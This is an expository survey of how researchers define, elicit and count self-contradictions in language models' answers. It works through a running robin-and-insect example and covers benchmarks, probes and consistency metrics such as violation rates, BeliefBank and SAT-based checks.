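# Measuring self-contradiction in language model beliefs, and whether easy inferences should count for more

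## What does it mean for a language model to contradict itself?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. A model can contradict itself by affirming some statements and, in another conversation, denying a statement that follows from them. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) observe in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* that users seldom stop at one question. Someone who asks several questions about one patient or one legal case can get advice that fits no possible situation. Evaluators care about contradictions because each one shows that at least one of the answers is false, even when nobody has an answer key.

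Researchers usually call the absence of such clashes "consistency", but they use the word loosely. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition; some of the definitions in use contradict each other. Some researchers mean freedom from logical contradiction, while others mean giving the same answer when a question is reworded. This report therefore needs to define a few terms first, including *elicited belief*, which is the verdict or probability that a model gives for a statement under a stated procedure. Whether anything in the model is a belief in a fuller sense is a separate question.

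### Robins and insects

Suppose that someone opens four separate conversations with a model and asks in each whether one statement is true. The model affirms three of them:

- Every robin is a bird.
- Every bird is warm-blooded.
- No warm-blooded animal is an insect.

In the fourth conversation it denies that no robin is an insect. (All four statements are true, if "warm-blooded" has its everyday sense, which covers birds and mammals.)

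The three affirmed statements *entail* the fourth, which means that if they are all true, it cannot be false. Entailment concerns only this link, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains at the outset. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) give an example in *BARDA*, a dataset of short inferences: a giraffe is a mammal; mammals lay eggs; so a giraffe lays eggs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false.

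A *derivation* is a sequence of steps, each allowed by a rule, that leads from premises to a conclusion. The robin example takes two steps. Every robin is a bird and every bird is warm-blooded, so every robin is warm-blooded. No warm-blooded animal is an insect, so no robin is an insect. The entailment holds whether or not anyone has gone through these steps, but the derivation is a way to find out that it holds. In standard first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some"), premises entail a conclusion exactly when the conclusion can be derived from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out the proofs of both directions. This equivalence guarantees that a derivation exists for every entailment, but not that it is short.

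A set of beliefs is *consistent* if all of them can be true together. By denying that no robin is an insect, the model implies that some robin is an insect. But its other three verdicts imply that this robin is a bird, therefore warm-blooded, and therefore not an insect, so the four verdicts cannot all be right. Any three of them can be right together. For example, if birds need not be warm-blooded, a robin could be both a bird and an insect without contradicting the other verdicts. A checker that compared the model's answers two at a time would therefore find no fault here. For this reason, Song, Son and Lee's *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* proposes judging whole sets of statements at once.

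Finally, a set of beliefs is *closed* if it contains everything its members entail. Formal theories of belief usually assume closure, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* acknowledges that this is unrealistic because it makes the believer "logically omniscient". A set can be consistent without being closed, as when someone believes the three premises about robins but has no opinion about the conclusion. A set can also be closed but inconsistent. Closure is undesirable in that case, because inconsistent premises entail every statement in classical logic, so the set would contain every statement.

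### Denials, gaps and changes of wording

If the model had answered "I don't know" to the question about robins and insects, it would have left a gap in closure but not contradicted itself. This distinction is easy to lose, partly because of the terminology. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* uses "entailment-closure failure" for cases where a model affirms the premises in separate queries and *denies* the conclusion. That is an inconsistency, which is worse than the gap the name suggests.

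Salla and colleagues distinguish denials from gaps by having models label each queried statement as entailed by a set of premises, contradicted by them, or unknown. A procedure then translates the labels into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that decides whether formulas can be true together) checks the result. The label "unknown" adds no formula, so a model that always gave it would never be inconsistent, and a method could improve its score just by making models answer "unknown" more often. Salla and colleagues checked for this when testing their own repair method and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17–19% with or without it.

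Other benchmarks count gaps and denials together, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model asserts both sides of a question. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, and counts a family as consistent only if all five answers are correct. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was set to high reasoning effort, its score on questions about "every" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. All of its mistakes in this category were answers of "Cannot be determined", which it gave to 119 of the 250 questions. It never answered yes when the correct answer was no, or the reverse. One can object that "cannot be determined" is itself a claim about what follows from the premises, and that it conflicts with a plain "yes" to an equivalent question. Still, hedging too much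 is a different fault from asserting both sides, and a score that combines them doesn't show which fault a model has.

Wording can also produce what looks like a contradiction. If a model affirms "no robin is an insect" but rejects "robins are never insects", it has failed to recognise that the two statements mean the same thing. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for this with pairs such as "*Homeland* premiered on ..." and "*Homeland* originally aired on ...", which should both be completed with the same television network. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) reports that many newer models become more likely to answer "Yes" when the question contains a phrase that seeks agreement, and that swapping a word for its opposite makes their answers inconsistent particularly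 often. A single denial about robins is therefore weak evidence about inference, and the evaluator has to rephrase the question to see whether the model gives the same answer.

Gu and Chen built such a control into their benchmark. Putting a sentence into the passive voice changes only its surface, whereas taking the contrapositive changes its logical form, turning "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model run without extended reasoning, got both the base question and the rewrite right in 98.7% of families for the passive voice, 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes cause the failures and surface changes do not. This seems broadly right, though a contrapositive also adds two negations and is harder to read. The line between rewording and inferring is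 blurry for very short inferences, because every statement entails its own paraphrases in almost no steps.

### Being consistent and being right

Whether a model contradicts itself is a separate question from whether its beliefs about robins are true. The model in the example gave three correct verdicts out of four and contradicted itself. Suppose a second model gives the same verdicts, except that it denies that every robin is a bird. It therefore holds that some robins are not birds and some robins are insects, while birds are warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals are never insects. This extra mistake removes the contradiction, so the second model is consistent even though only two of its four verdicts are correct.

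Published scores also show that a more consistent model can be less accurate. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a type of question, whatever the subject. It is 100% consistent by design and 23.1% accurate. The most consistent real model they tested, a version of Google's BERT, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. Clark and colleagues found a less artificial example among models from 2023 and earlier. They took the inferences where a model accepted both the premises and the inference itself, and counted how often it also accepted the conclusion. GPT-3 curie, the smallest model in the test, did so 98.1% of the time, against 93.1% for GPT-4, although its factual accuracy was only 74.1% against GPT-4's 87.1%. Curie scored higher on consistency because it accepted nearly everything. It accepted both the premises and the inference in 2,598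 of 3,000 cases, when both were correct in only 1,178.

A model can also have high accuracy and low consistency. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests eighteen models on 493 sets of logically related questions. GPT-4.1, the most consistent of them, answered 83.0% of single questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. The size of the sets helps explain the gap. Each contains about four questions, and a model that erred at random on 17% of its answers would get all four right only about half the time. Only perfect accuracy guarantees consistency, since truths never contradict one another, but an error doesn't always cause a contradiction. In the robin example, a single wrong verdict makes the set inconsistent if it is on the conclusion, but not if it is on one of the premises.

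### Where the two statements stand

A model can contradict itself within one answer. *Lost in Stories* tests for this in long fiction, using 2,000 prompts, and finds that contradictions mostly concern facts and times and tend to appear around the middle of the story. A model can also contradict something it said earlier. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that breaks a model's explanation of its answer into simple subject-predicate-object claims, then writes yes-or-no follow-up questions whose answers the explanation already fixes. If the model then rejects a claim from its explanation, the system records an inconsistency. The robin example is another type, a *cross-query contradiction*, because the answers come from separate conversations.

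Within an answer or a conversation, a model's earlier words are part of the text it is continuing, so a contradiction means that it failed to use information in that text. Between separate conversations, only the trained model itself carries over, unless the product adds a memory. Salla and colleagues have the model answer each question alone in one setup and let it see its previous answers in another. Seeing them does not always help, because the model may build on an early mistake.

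Their tests also differ from the robin example in who supplies the premises. Salla and colleagues provide them in what they call a case file and ask the model what follows. In the robin example, the premises are the model's own answers, so the contradiction is between things the model has affirmed about the world, with no supposition involved.

### Making a contradiction and noticing one

Benchmarks also use the word "consistency" for a different task, in which the model judges whether statements written by someone else conflict. A model can do badly at this without contradicting itself. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports on models that had to find a name in a long text where two passages gave different names. In texts of about 1,000 words, nearly every reply gave one name and never mentioned the other. The prompt had asked for "only the full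 name", which discouraged mentioning the conflict, but the models still left most conflicts unmentioned without that instruction. The models overlooked contradictions in the text they read, but the test doesn't measure whether their own beliefs conflict.

Such a test can mislead even as a measure of detection. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gives models inconsistent premises and scores the label "Indeterminate" as correct, but does not instruct them in the prompt to use that label when premises conflict. The paper acknowledges that a wrong answer may show only how the model understood the labels.

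The strongest evidence that avoiding errors and noticing them are separate abilities comes from proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models' failed proofs often contain trivial logical errors. For each of the nine best models, the researchers took every proof with a faulty inference, picked one such step, and asked the same model whether the step's conclusion followed from its premises. Every model correctly said that it did not. The researchers call this "epistemic instability". A model that is good at spotting bad inferences may still make them in its own work, so a detection benchmark cannot replace a test of self-contradiction.

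### Obvious and less obvious consequences

The robin contradiction is easy to see once the four answers are side by side, but other contradictions are harder to see. Suppose a model affirms that 391 is prime without having factored it. The statement is false, because 17 × 23 = 391, but to discover the mistake the model would need to find a factor. Someone trying the primes in order would have to rule out 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 before finding that 17 divides 391. Now suppose another model has just affirmed that 17 × 23 = 391, and then affirms that 391 is prime. It can discover the mistake in one step, because a product of two smaller whole numbers is not prime.

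Both models are inconsistent under the definition. The rules of arithmetic entail that 391 is not prime, so anyone who accepts those rules and calls 391 prime has inconsistent beliefs, whether or not they have seen the factors. The cases differ in *derivation difficulty*, which is how hard it is to get from what the model has affirmed to the consequence it denies. Most people would judge the model that had seen the factors more harshly, but a plain count of contradictions records one for each model.

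## How can one find out what a model believes?

In the robin example, the model's four verdicts were given. To get such verdicts, an evaluator has to make choices that can each create or hide a contradiction: how to phrase the question, how often to ask it, what else to put in the conversation, and whether to let the model reason before it answers.

### Asking for a verdict

The simplest procedure is to ask a model whether a statement is true and accept only "true" or "false" as an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) justifies this with a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement, or text that agrees with it, when asked about it directly. As in the work of Clark and colleagues, the study considers only cases where the model affirms both "A" and "if A, then B", and tests whether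 it also accepts B.

A forced choice assumes that the model has a view. A model without one will still answer, and its answer may not look like a guess. In *Shared Imagination*, one model writes a multiple-choice question about a concept it has invented, and another model answers it in a new session. No answer is factually correct, yet the models agree surprisingly often.

Offering "unknown" as a third answer lets the model decline. This assumes that the model picks "unknown" when it has no view, but GPT-5.4's many answers of "Cannot be determined" in Gu and Chen's test show that the assumption can fail. It is also unclear how sure a model should be before it stops answering "unknown".

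An evaluator can avoid that threshold by asking for a probability between 0 and 1. This assumes that the stated number matches whatever guides the model's other answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this assumption on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rougher estimate of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined. It was much less predictive in weak models.

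*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested whether the confidence that models state in their own answers predicts whether those answers are right. Across 16 models and six benchmarks, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If one picked a right and a wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence about half the time, as it would by chance. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result, because they tested whether stated confidence predicts what else the model will say, which matters more for measuring consistency.

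### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an evaluator can also read off how probable the answer "True" is. Some models lean towards "True" whatever the question. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) corrects for this by asking about both a statement $E$ and its negation $\neg E$:

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{True} \mid E) - p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True} \mid E) + p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}$$

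The score runs from −1 (firm disbelief) to 1 (firm belief). Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for a statement. The score is 0.8 if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.1 for the negation, but only 0.2 if it gives 0.6, because much of the 0.9 came from a tendency to agree.

This procedure assumes that the verdict comes in the first token of the reply. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of models that grade text, points out that reasoning models deliberate before they answer and that many providers no longer reveal token probabilities. Evaluators of current models therefore often must use *repeated sampling*. They ask the same question many times and use the frequency of an answer to measure how strongly the model holds it.

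Frequency can mislead too, since something in the prompt may favour the same answer every time. Wu and colleagues address this by putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, they precede a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and compute

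$$C3 = 1 - D,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They call this *cross-contextual consistency*. It measures whether one answer stays the same in different surroundings, which is narrower than whether several answers can be true together.

Wu and colleagues ran the test on 16 models and six benchmarks, and ran one of the benchmarks on ten more models. On arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% when they only repeated the prompt. On high-school statistics the figures were 60% and 58%, not much better than chance. They also found questions that models consistently got wrong. This is a problem if the test is meant to measure accuracy, but not if it is meant to measure belief, because a false answer that a model gives consistently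 is a better candidate for a belief than a correct answer that it gives inconsistently.

### Probes on internal activations

The procedures so far depend on the model's output. A *probe* instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many true and false sentences and fit a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The result is usually a direction in the space of activations, and the probe rates a new sentence as more likely to be true the further its activations lie along that direction. Some methods need labelled examples, but Contrast-Consistent Search uses no labels and looks for a direction on which the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one.

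A probe is useful here only if its direction tracks what the model treats as true, rather than something correlated with truth, such as how many people believe a sentence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports two criticisms on this point. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on negated versions of their data, even when the training data included negated sentences. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an arbitrary probe can meet the training objective of Contrast-Consistent Search as well as any probe the method finds.

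Schouten and colleagues then tested the consistency of probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They placed a premise before a hypothesis and measured how much the probe's probability for the hypothesis changed. A relevant premise should change it, but an unrelated sentence or random characters should not. For probes trained on hypotheses alone, irrelevant text often changed the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. Probes trained with premises did better, but still not well. On science questions, the most accurate probe for the smaller Llama 2 model classified 96% of the hypotheses correctly, yet an unrelated premise changed its probability 58% as much as a relevant one. An evaluator using such a probe could mistake the effects of irrelevant context for contradictions in the model's beliefs.

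The same study also contains evidence in favour of probes. When the researchers shifted the activations for a premise along the probe's direction, so that the premise registered as less true, the probability of the conclusions it entailed fell by about ten percentage points at most. This suggests that the model uses the direction, at least to some extent, when it draws inferences.

Probe readings can also change for reasons that have little to do with a particular belief. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports average readings of 0.90 for true statements and 0.02 for false ones in an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on three sets of false facts narrowed this gap from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. But training on mathematics also narrowed it, to 0.75, so a narrower gap alone doesn't show that the model came to believe falsehoods.

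### Fresh conversations, shared contexts and reasoning

Asking each question in a new conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly within one context and found that their probabilities fluctuated at first and then settled. The tenth answer may therefore be steadier than the first but no closer to what the model would say in a new conversation.

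In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the context grows. They designed multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. If only one option were correct, a model that could solve the problem would tend to choose it both before and after the context was extended, and would look consistent whether or not its earlier belief had any influence. Scores for yes-or-no answers need a similar control for items that a model already gets right.

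Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved belief consistency, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency do not necessarily go together. If they are right, a benchmark that counts only logical errors may miss an improvement in belief consistency.

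Letting a model reason before it answers gives it a chance to work out what follows from its other beliefs, but it also adds a source of variation. For each of 30 cases per domain, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning and then five separate probability estimates from each piece. They did this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the estimate.

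A model may reason differently in two new conversations and give an answer in each that fits its reasoning there. It is therefore unclear whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to the model together with the text of a particular conversation. An evaluator who wants to attribute a contradiction to the trained model needs several samples of reasoning for each question.

### What can pass for a contradiction

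Some clashes between answers have less interesting explanations, which an evaluator has to rule out first. The most basic is *sampling noise*. *Jagged Judges* measured it in nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by repeating the same prompt, adding random characters to it, or swapping the order of two arguments. The models changed their verdicts 2–9% of the time on average, on items the researchers chose because models were likely to be uncertain about them.

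Even a low rate of random error can produce contradictions. Suppose a model normally affirms all four statements about robins but slips at random on 5% of its answers. It will contradict itself when it affirms the three premises but slips on the conclusion, which happens in about 4% of runs (0.05 × 0.95³). Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per statement from 5% to about 0.1%, if the slips are independent.

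*Misread negations* are another cause. If a model overlooks the "no" in "no robin is an insect", its denial applies to a different statement. The control is to ask about the opposite statement too, "some robin is an insect". A model that denies both has not taken a clear position. Schouten and colleagues build this control into their probes by averaging the probability of the affirmed version with one minus the probability of the negated version.

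An *ambiguous sentence* can make two compatible answers look incompatible. Schouten and colleagues use pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The first supports the second only if both are about the same children, so their prompt first tells the model that it is looking at a picture. Rephrasing a sentence can reveal ambiguity, but Wu and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by a model may change the meaning. Someone therefore has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Wu and colleagues' own method does not change the question's wording.

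*Generic claims* allow exceptions. Most people accept "birds fly" although they know that penguins don't. So a model that affirms "birds fly" and "penguins are birds" but denies "penguins fly" has not contradicted itself. The evaluator should ask about "every bird flies". If the model affirms that too, it has contradicted itself. The premises about robins use "every" and "no" for this reason.

Finally, a model's answers may differ because it changed its mind for a good reason. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that some new information should change a model's beliefs and some should not. Asking each question in a fresh conversation rules out this explanation, provided the prompts add no evidence of their own. Within one conversation, the evaluator has to check whether anything between the two answers justified the change.

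In *Jagged Judges*, scripted pushback changed 25–71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Where the researchers knew the correct verdict, far more changes led away from it than towards it. One form of pushback was an invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. A model that cannot check this claim might reasonably give it some weight, so not every change was a failure. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* suggests a fairer standard, that a model should not give way more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can be stubborn or deferential overall and still meet this standard.

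### Inconsistent beliefs or no beliefs?

If a model's answers still clash after all these controls, researchers can describe the clash in two ways, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows. The study has a model make a false claim and then asks a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim. If the follow-up answer conflicts with the claim, the study takes this as a sign that the model stated the claim without believing it. A consistency benchmark would count the same two answers as inconsistent beliefs.

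Those who doubt that models have beliefs can point to how easily the models' answers vary. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* that models often lack stable internal representations to anchor their responses over a long dialogue. They tested whether a model sticks to a goal that nobody has stated in the conversation. This is quite different from the robin case, where the model can draw on what it learned in training each time someone asks.

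Wu and colleagues offer a description between the two extremes. They treat a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Different answers may then come from different views, each of which is consistent. This creates a problem for using majority answers to control for noise, as recommended above. Suppose a model has three equally probable views about robins. In each view, a different one of the three premises is false, and so is the conclusion that no robin is an insect. Each view is consistent, because a premise is false along with the conclusion. Yet each premise is true in two of the three views, so the majority answers affirm all three premises and deny the conclusion that follows from them. Evaluators should therefore report how divided the answers were, since majorities of 67% and 99% support very different conclusions.

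The case for attributing beliefs rests on prediction. Smolin and Wilder start from a view called *interpretationism*, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They assume that a model's degree of belief in each case is a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, and that the probability of choosing an action $a_j$ depends on it as follows:

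$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The condition $\beta_j > 0$ requires a model with a higher degree of belief to be more likely to act on it, for example by screening the patient. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on one set of cases. They then inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers on new cases and predicted the rest.

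For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, so a single degree of belief captured about as much as a more complicated account.

Some apparent contradictions also followed a pattern. Smolin and Wilder framed the same decision in three ways, for instance as "screen if the probability is at least 33.3%", as a choice where missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and as a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who only maximises the expected result would act at the same probability each time. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, while the strongest models showed little difference. A weak model that declines a favourable bet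 may therefore have a degree of belief but act on it at different probabilities depending on how the decision is framed.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of these results and still deny that models have beliefs. A simple rule such as "older patients are more likely to be ill" would also make many answers predictable from one number, and few people would say the rule has beliefs. The study also doesn't test whether beliefs about different statements fit together, because the 16 prompts about a case all concern the same unknown, such as whether one patient is ill. A model could have a stable degree of belief in each of the four statements about robins and still contradict itself.

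The two readings lead to different expectations about the robin case. If the model has no belief about robins and insects, rewording the question or sampling again should often reverse its denial. An evaluator should then record an unsettled verdict instead of a contradiction. If the denial is as stable as the three affirmations, it is hard to justify calling only the affirmations beliefs. A sceptic could still refuse to call any of the four answers a belief, for example by citing the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's claim that having a belief requires drawing at least some inferences from it.

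## How are contradictions between yes-or-no answers counted?

Once an evaluator has stable verdicts on a set of statements, they can count the contradictions in several ways, and the same verdicts can score well on one count and badly on another. Many counts start from a list of *constraints*, which are logical relations that limit which verdicts can be true together. For example, "If a poodle is a dog, a poodle is an animal" is a constraint. A model breaks it by affirming that a poodle is a dog but denying that a poodle is an animal.

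### Constraints that apply

Suppose an evaluator checks ten such constraints. The model affirms the condition in eight of them and denies the conclusion in two of those eight. Dividing two by ten gives a violation rate of 20%. But the model denies the condition in the other two constraints, so it cannot violate them, whatever it answers about the conclusion. Dividing by the eight that apply gives 25%.

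Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) defined both rates in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. They studied models that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One of their constraints was that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Let $N$ be the number of groups of examples, $A$ the number of groups in which at least one constraint applies, and $V$ the number in which the model breaks at least one. The *global* violation rate $\rho$ and the *conditional* violation rate $\tau$ are

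$$\rho = \frac{V}{N}, \qquad \tau = \frac{V}{A}.$$

The two rates can differ greatly. A version of BERT had a global rate of 18.6% on this constraint and a conditional rate of 60.3%. The constraint applied to only about 31% of the pairs (18.6/60.3), because the model seldom labelled anything a contradiction. When it did label a pair a contradiction in at least one order, it withheld the label in the other order about 60% of the time. As Li and colleagues point out, a model can lower its global rate just by rarely affirming the conditions.

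The conditional rate's weakness is that it depends on how the evaluator writes the constraints. "If it is a dog, it is an animal" rules out the same pair of answers as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog", but the second form applies only where the model denies that something is an animal. Rewriting all ten constraints this way keeps the two violations and leaves at most two other cases where a constraint applies. The conditional rate for the same answers therefore rises from 25% to between 50% and 100%, while the global rate stays at 20%. This means conditional rates are comparable only between models tested on the same constraints in the same form.

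### BeliefBank and its weights

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used the conditional rate in *BeliefBank*, a system that stores a model's answers and repairs clashes among them. They counted single constraints instead of groups:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{constraints with the condition affirmed and the conclusion denied}}{\text{constraints with the condition affirmed}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \tau$$

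Their 2,612 constraints included 1,836 implications such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and 388 pairs of rules such as "a bird is not a fish" and "a fish is not a bird". They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, about 85 animals and plants, and its consistency was 72.5%.

Each constraint also has a weight, but the formula for $\tau$ doesn't use it, so breaking a heavily weighted constraint counts no more than breaking any other. The repair step uses the weights as penalties. In that step, a program called a weighted MaxSAT solver looks for the yes-or-no verdicts with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a constraint adds its weight to the total, and overriding one of the model's answers adds an amount that rises with the model's confidence in that answer. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which a constraint forbids. Rejecting "plant" would have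 broken many other constraints, such as the one that every tree is a plant, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". Over the whole test, the repairs raised consistency to 96.0% and accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8 on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model rejects truths or accepts falsehoods.

The published system has only two weights, one for implications and pairs of exclusive categories, and one for weaker rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or ...". Kassner and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and kept the one that gave the most accurate answers on facts about seven animals and plants. In an earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), they asked three crowd workers whether each rule holds always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never, and calibrated the average of their answers.

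The weights in the draft reflected how reliable a rule is, and those in the final paper reflect what works best for repair. Neither set reflects how hard it is to see that the conclusion follows. Weighting by that difficulty would have made little difference on this dataset, since almost every constraint takes a single step of inference.

The unreliable rules are also a problem for the consistency score because, like "birds fly", they allow exceptions, so a model can break one without contradicting itself. Several weak rules together can also make the solver change a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this, partly because rats catch mice and have tails.

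### Whether all the answers can be true

A violation rate covers only the constraints on the evaluator's list. Salla and colleagues instead check whether all of a model's answers can be true together, along with the case file that they supply. Write $\phi$ for the premises in the file and $\psi_i$ for the formula that expresses the model's answer to question $i$. After $t$ questions, the model is committed to

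$$B_t = \phi \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \psi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The answers so far are consistent if $B_t$ is *satisfiable*, which means that some assignment of "true" and "false" makes all of it true.

The robin example shows how a solver finds this out. The model's denial implies that some robin is an insect. Let $b$, $w$ and $i$ stand for the claims that this robin is a bird, is warm-blooded and is an insect. The four answers then become

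$$b, \qquad b \rightarrow w, \qquad w \rightarrow \neg i, \qquad i.$$

The first formula forces the solver to make $b$ true. The second then forces it to make $w$ true, and the third to make $i$ false, but the fourth requires $i$ to be true. The solver never had to choose between values, so it has no alternative to try, and the formulas are unsatisfiable. With a formula such as "$b$ or $w$", the solver would have to try one option and, if it failed, go back and try the other. When the formulas are unsatisfiable, the solver can also return an *unsat core*, a group of formulas that cannot all be true together. Here the core contains all four.

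The language model itself translates the problem into the formulas that the solver checks, so a mistranslation can make the solver's result wrong. Salla and colleagues had people check a sample of the translations, and 91–95% were correct, depending on the type of problem.

They compute several scores from these checks. Their main measure, *set-level consistency*, is the share of question sets for which the final $B_n$ is satisfiable. *Contradiction density* is the share of steps at which $B_{t-1}$ is satisfiable but $B_t$ is not. *Revision cost* is the average number of commitments that must change to make the set satisfiable again. The robin answers fail the set-level test. Their contradiction density is 1/4, because the clash appears at the fourth of four steps, and their revision cost is 1, because changing any one of the four answers removes the clash.

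Contradiction density doesn't count every clash in a set of answers. Adding answers can't make an unsatisfiable set satisfiable, so a set switches from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at most once unless someone repairs the answers along the way. A set of five answers with one clash therefore has the same density, 1/5, as a set of five with several.

Revision cost does distinguish a set of answers that needs one change from a set that needs several, but the published figures are hard to interpret. Replacing every wrong answer with the right one always restores consistency, so the revision cost, counted in answers, can never exceed the number of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, asked for direct answers, got 80% right. A set has 5.1 questions on average, so that is about one wrong answer per set, yet the model's reported revision cost is 1.9. This average must include consistent sets at zero, because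 an inconsistent set needs at least one change and the same model scores 0.3 after repair. The figure may count formulas instead of answers, since one answer can yield several formulas.

Because the premises are part of $B_t$, a single answer can make a set unsatisfiable without contradicting any other answer. If the case file contained the three premises about robins, a model that denied the conclusion would fail even if that were the only question. Set-level consistency on this benchmark therefore reflects both misreadings of the file and contradictions between answers.

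### The smallest sets that clash

A set of answers that fails the test may contain a few that contradict each other and many that play no part in the contradiction. To find the contradiction, logicians look for a *minimal inconsistent subset*, a group of statements that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were removed. The four robin answers form one such subset.

Checking statements two at a time misses this clash, and He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* that such checks can fail with as few as three statements. Their example amounts to saying of three coins that A and B show different faces, B and C show different faces, and C and A show different faces. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because a coin has only two faces.

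Comparing pairs also produces false alarms, as Song and colleagues warn, and these accumulate as a set of statements grows. Thirty statements form 435 pairs. If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag about 99% of consistent sets of this size.

He and colleagues use a language model as the checker, asking it whether a group of statements is consistent. They search for a minimal inconsistent subset, or clash, with QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. It splits the statements into halves, holds one half fixed, and tests which statements from the other half are needed for the clash. Then it does the same with the roles reversed. It repeats this halving until it finds a clash. For a clash of $k$ statements among $n$, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to $k \log n$, as long as the checker makes no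 mistakes. Repairing the whole set means removing the fewest statements that break every clash. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ clash and $a$, $d$ and $e$ clash, removing $a$ is enough.

The method worked better than showing a model all the statements at once and asking it to select a consistent set. On sets of 30 claims, Claude 3.7 kept 85% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly, and 98% with the search. But the planted contradictions in that test were all between two claims, so the result is weak evidence about how the search handles clashes like the one between the coins. On artificial data that included clashes among three statements, the search raised F1 only from 0.64 to 0.72.

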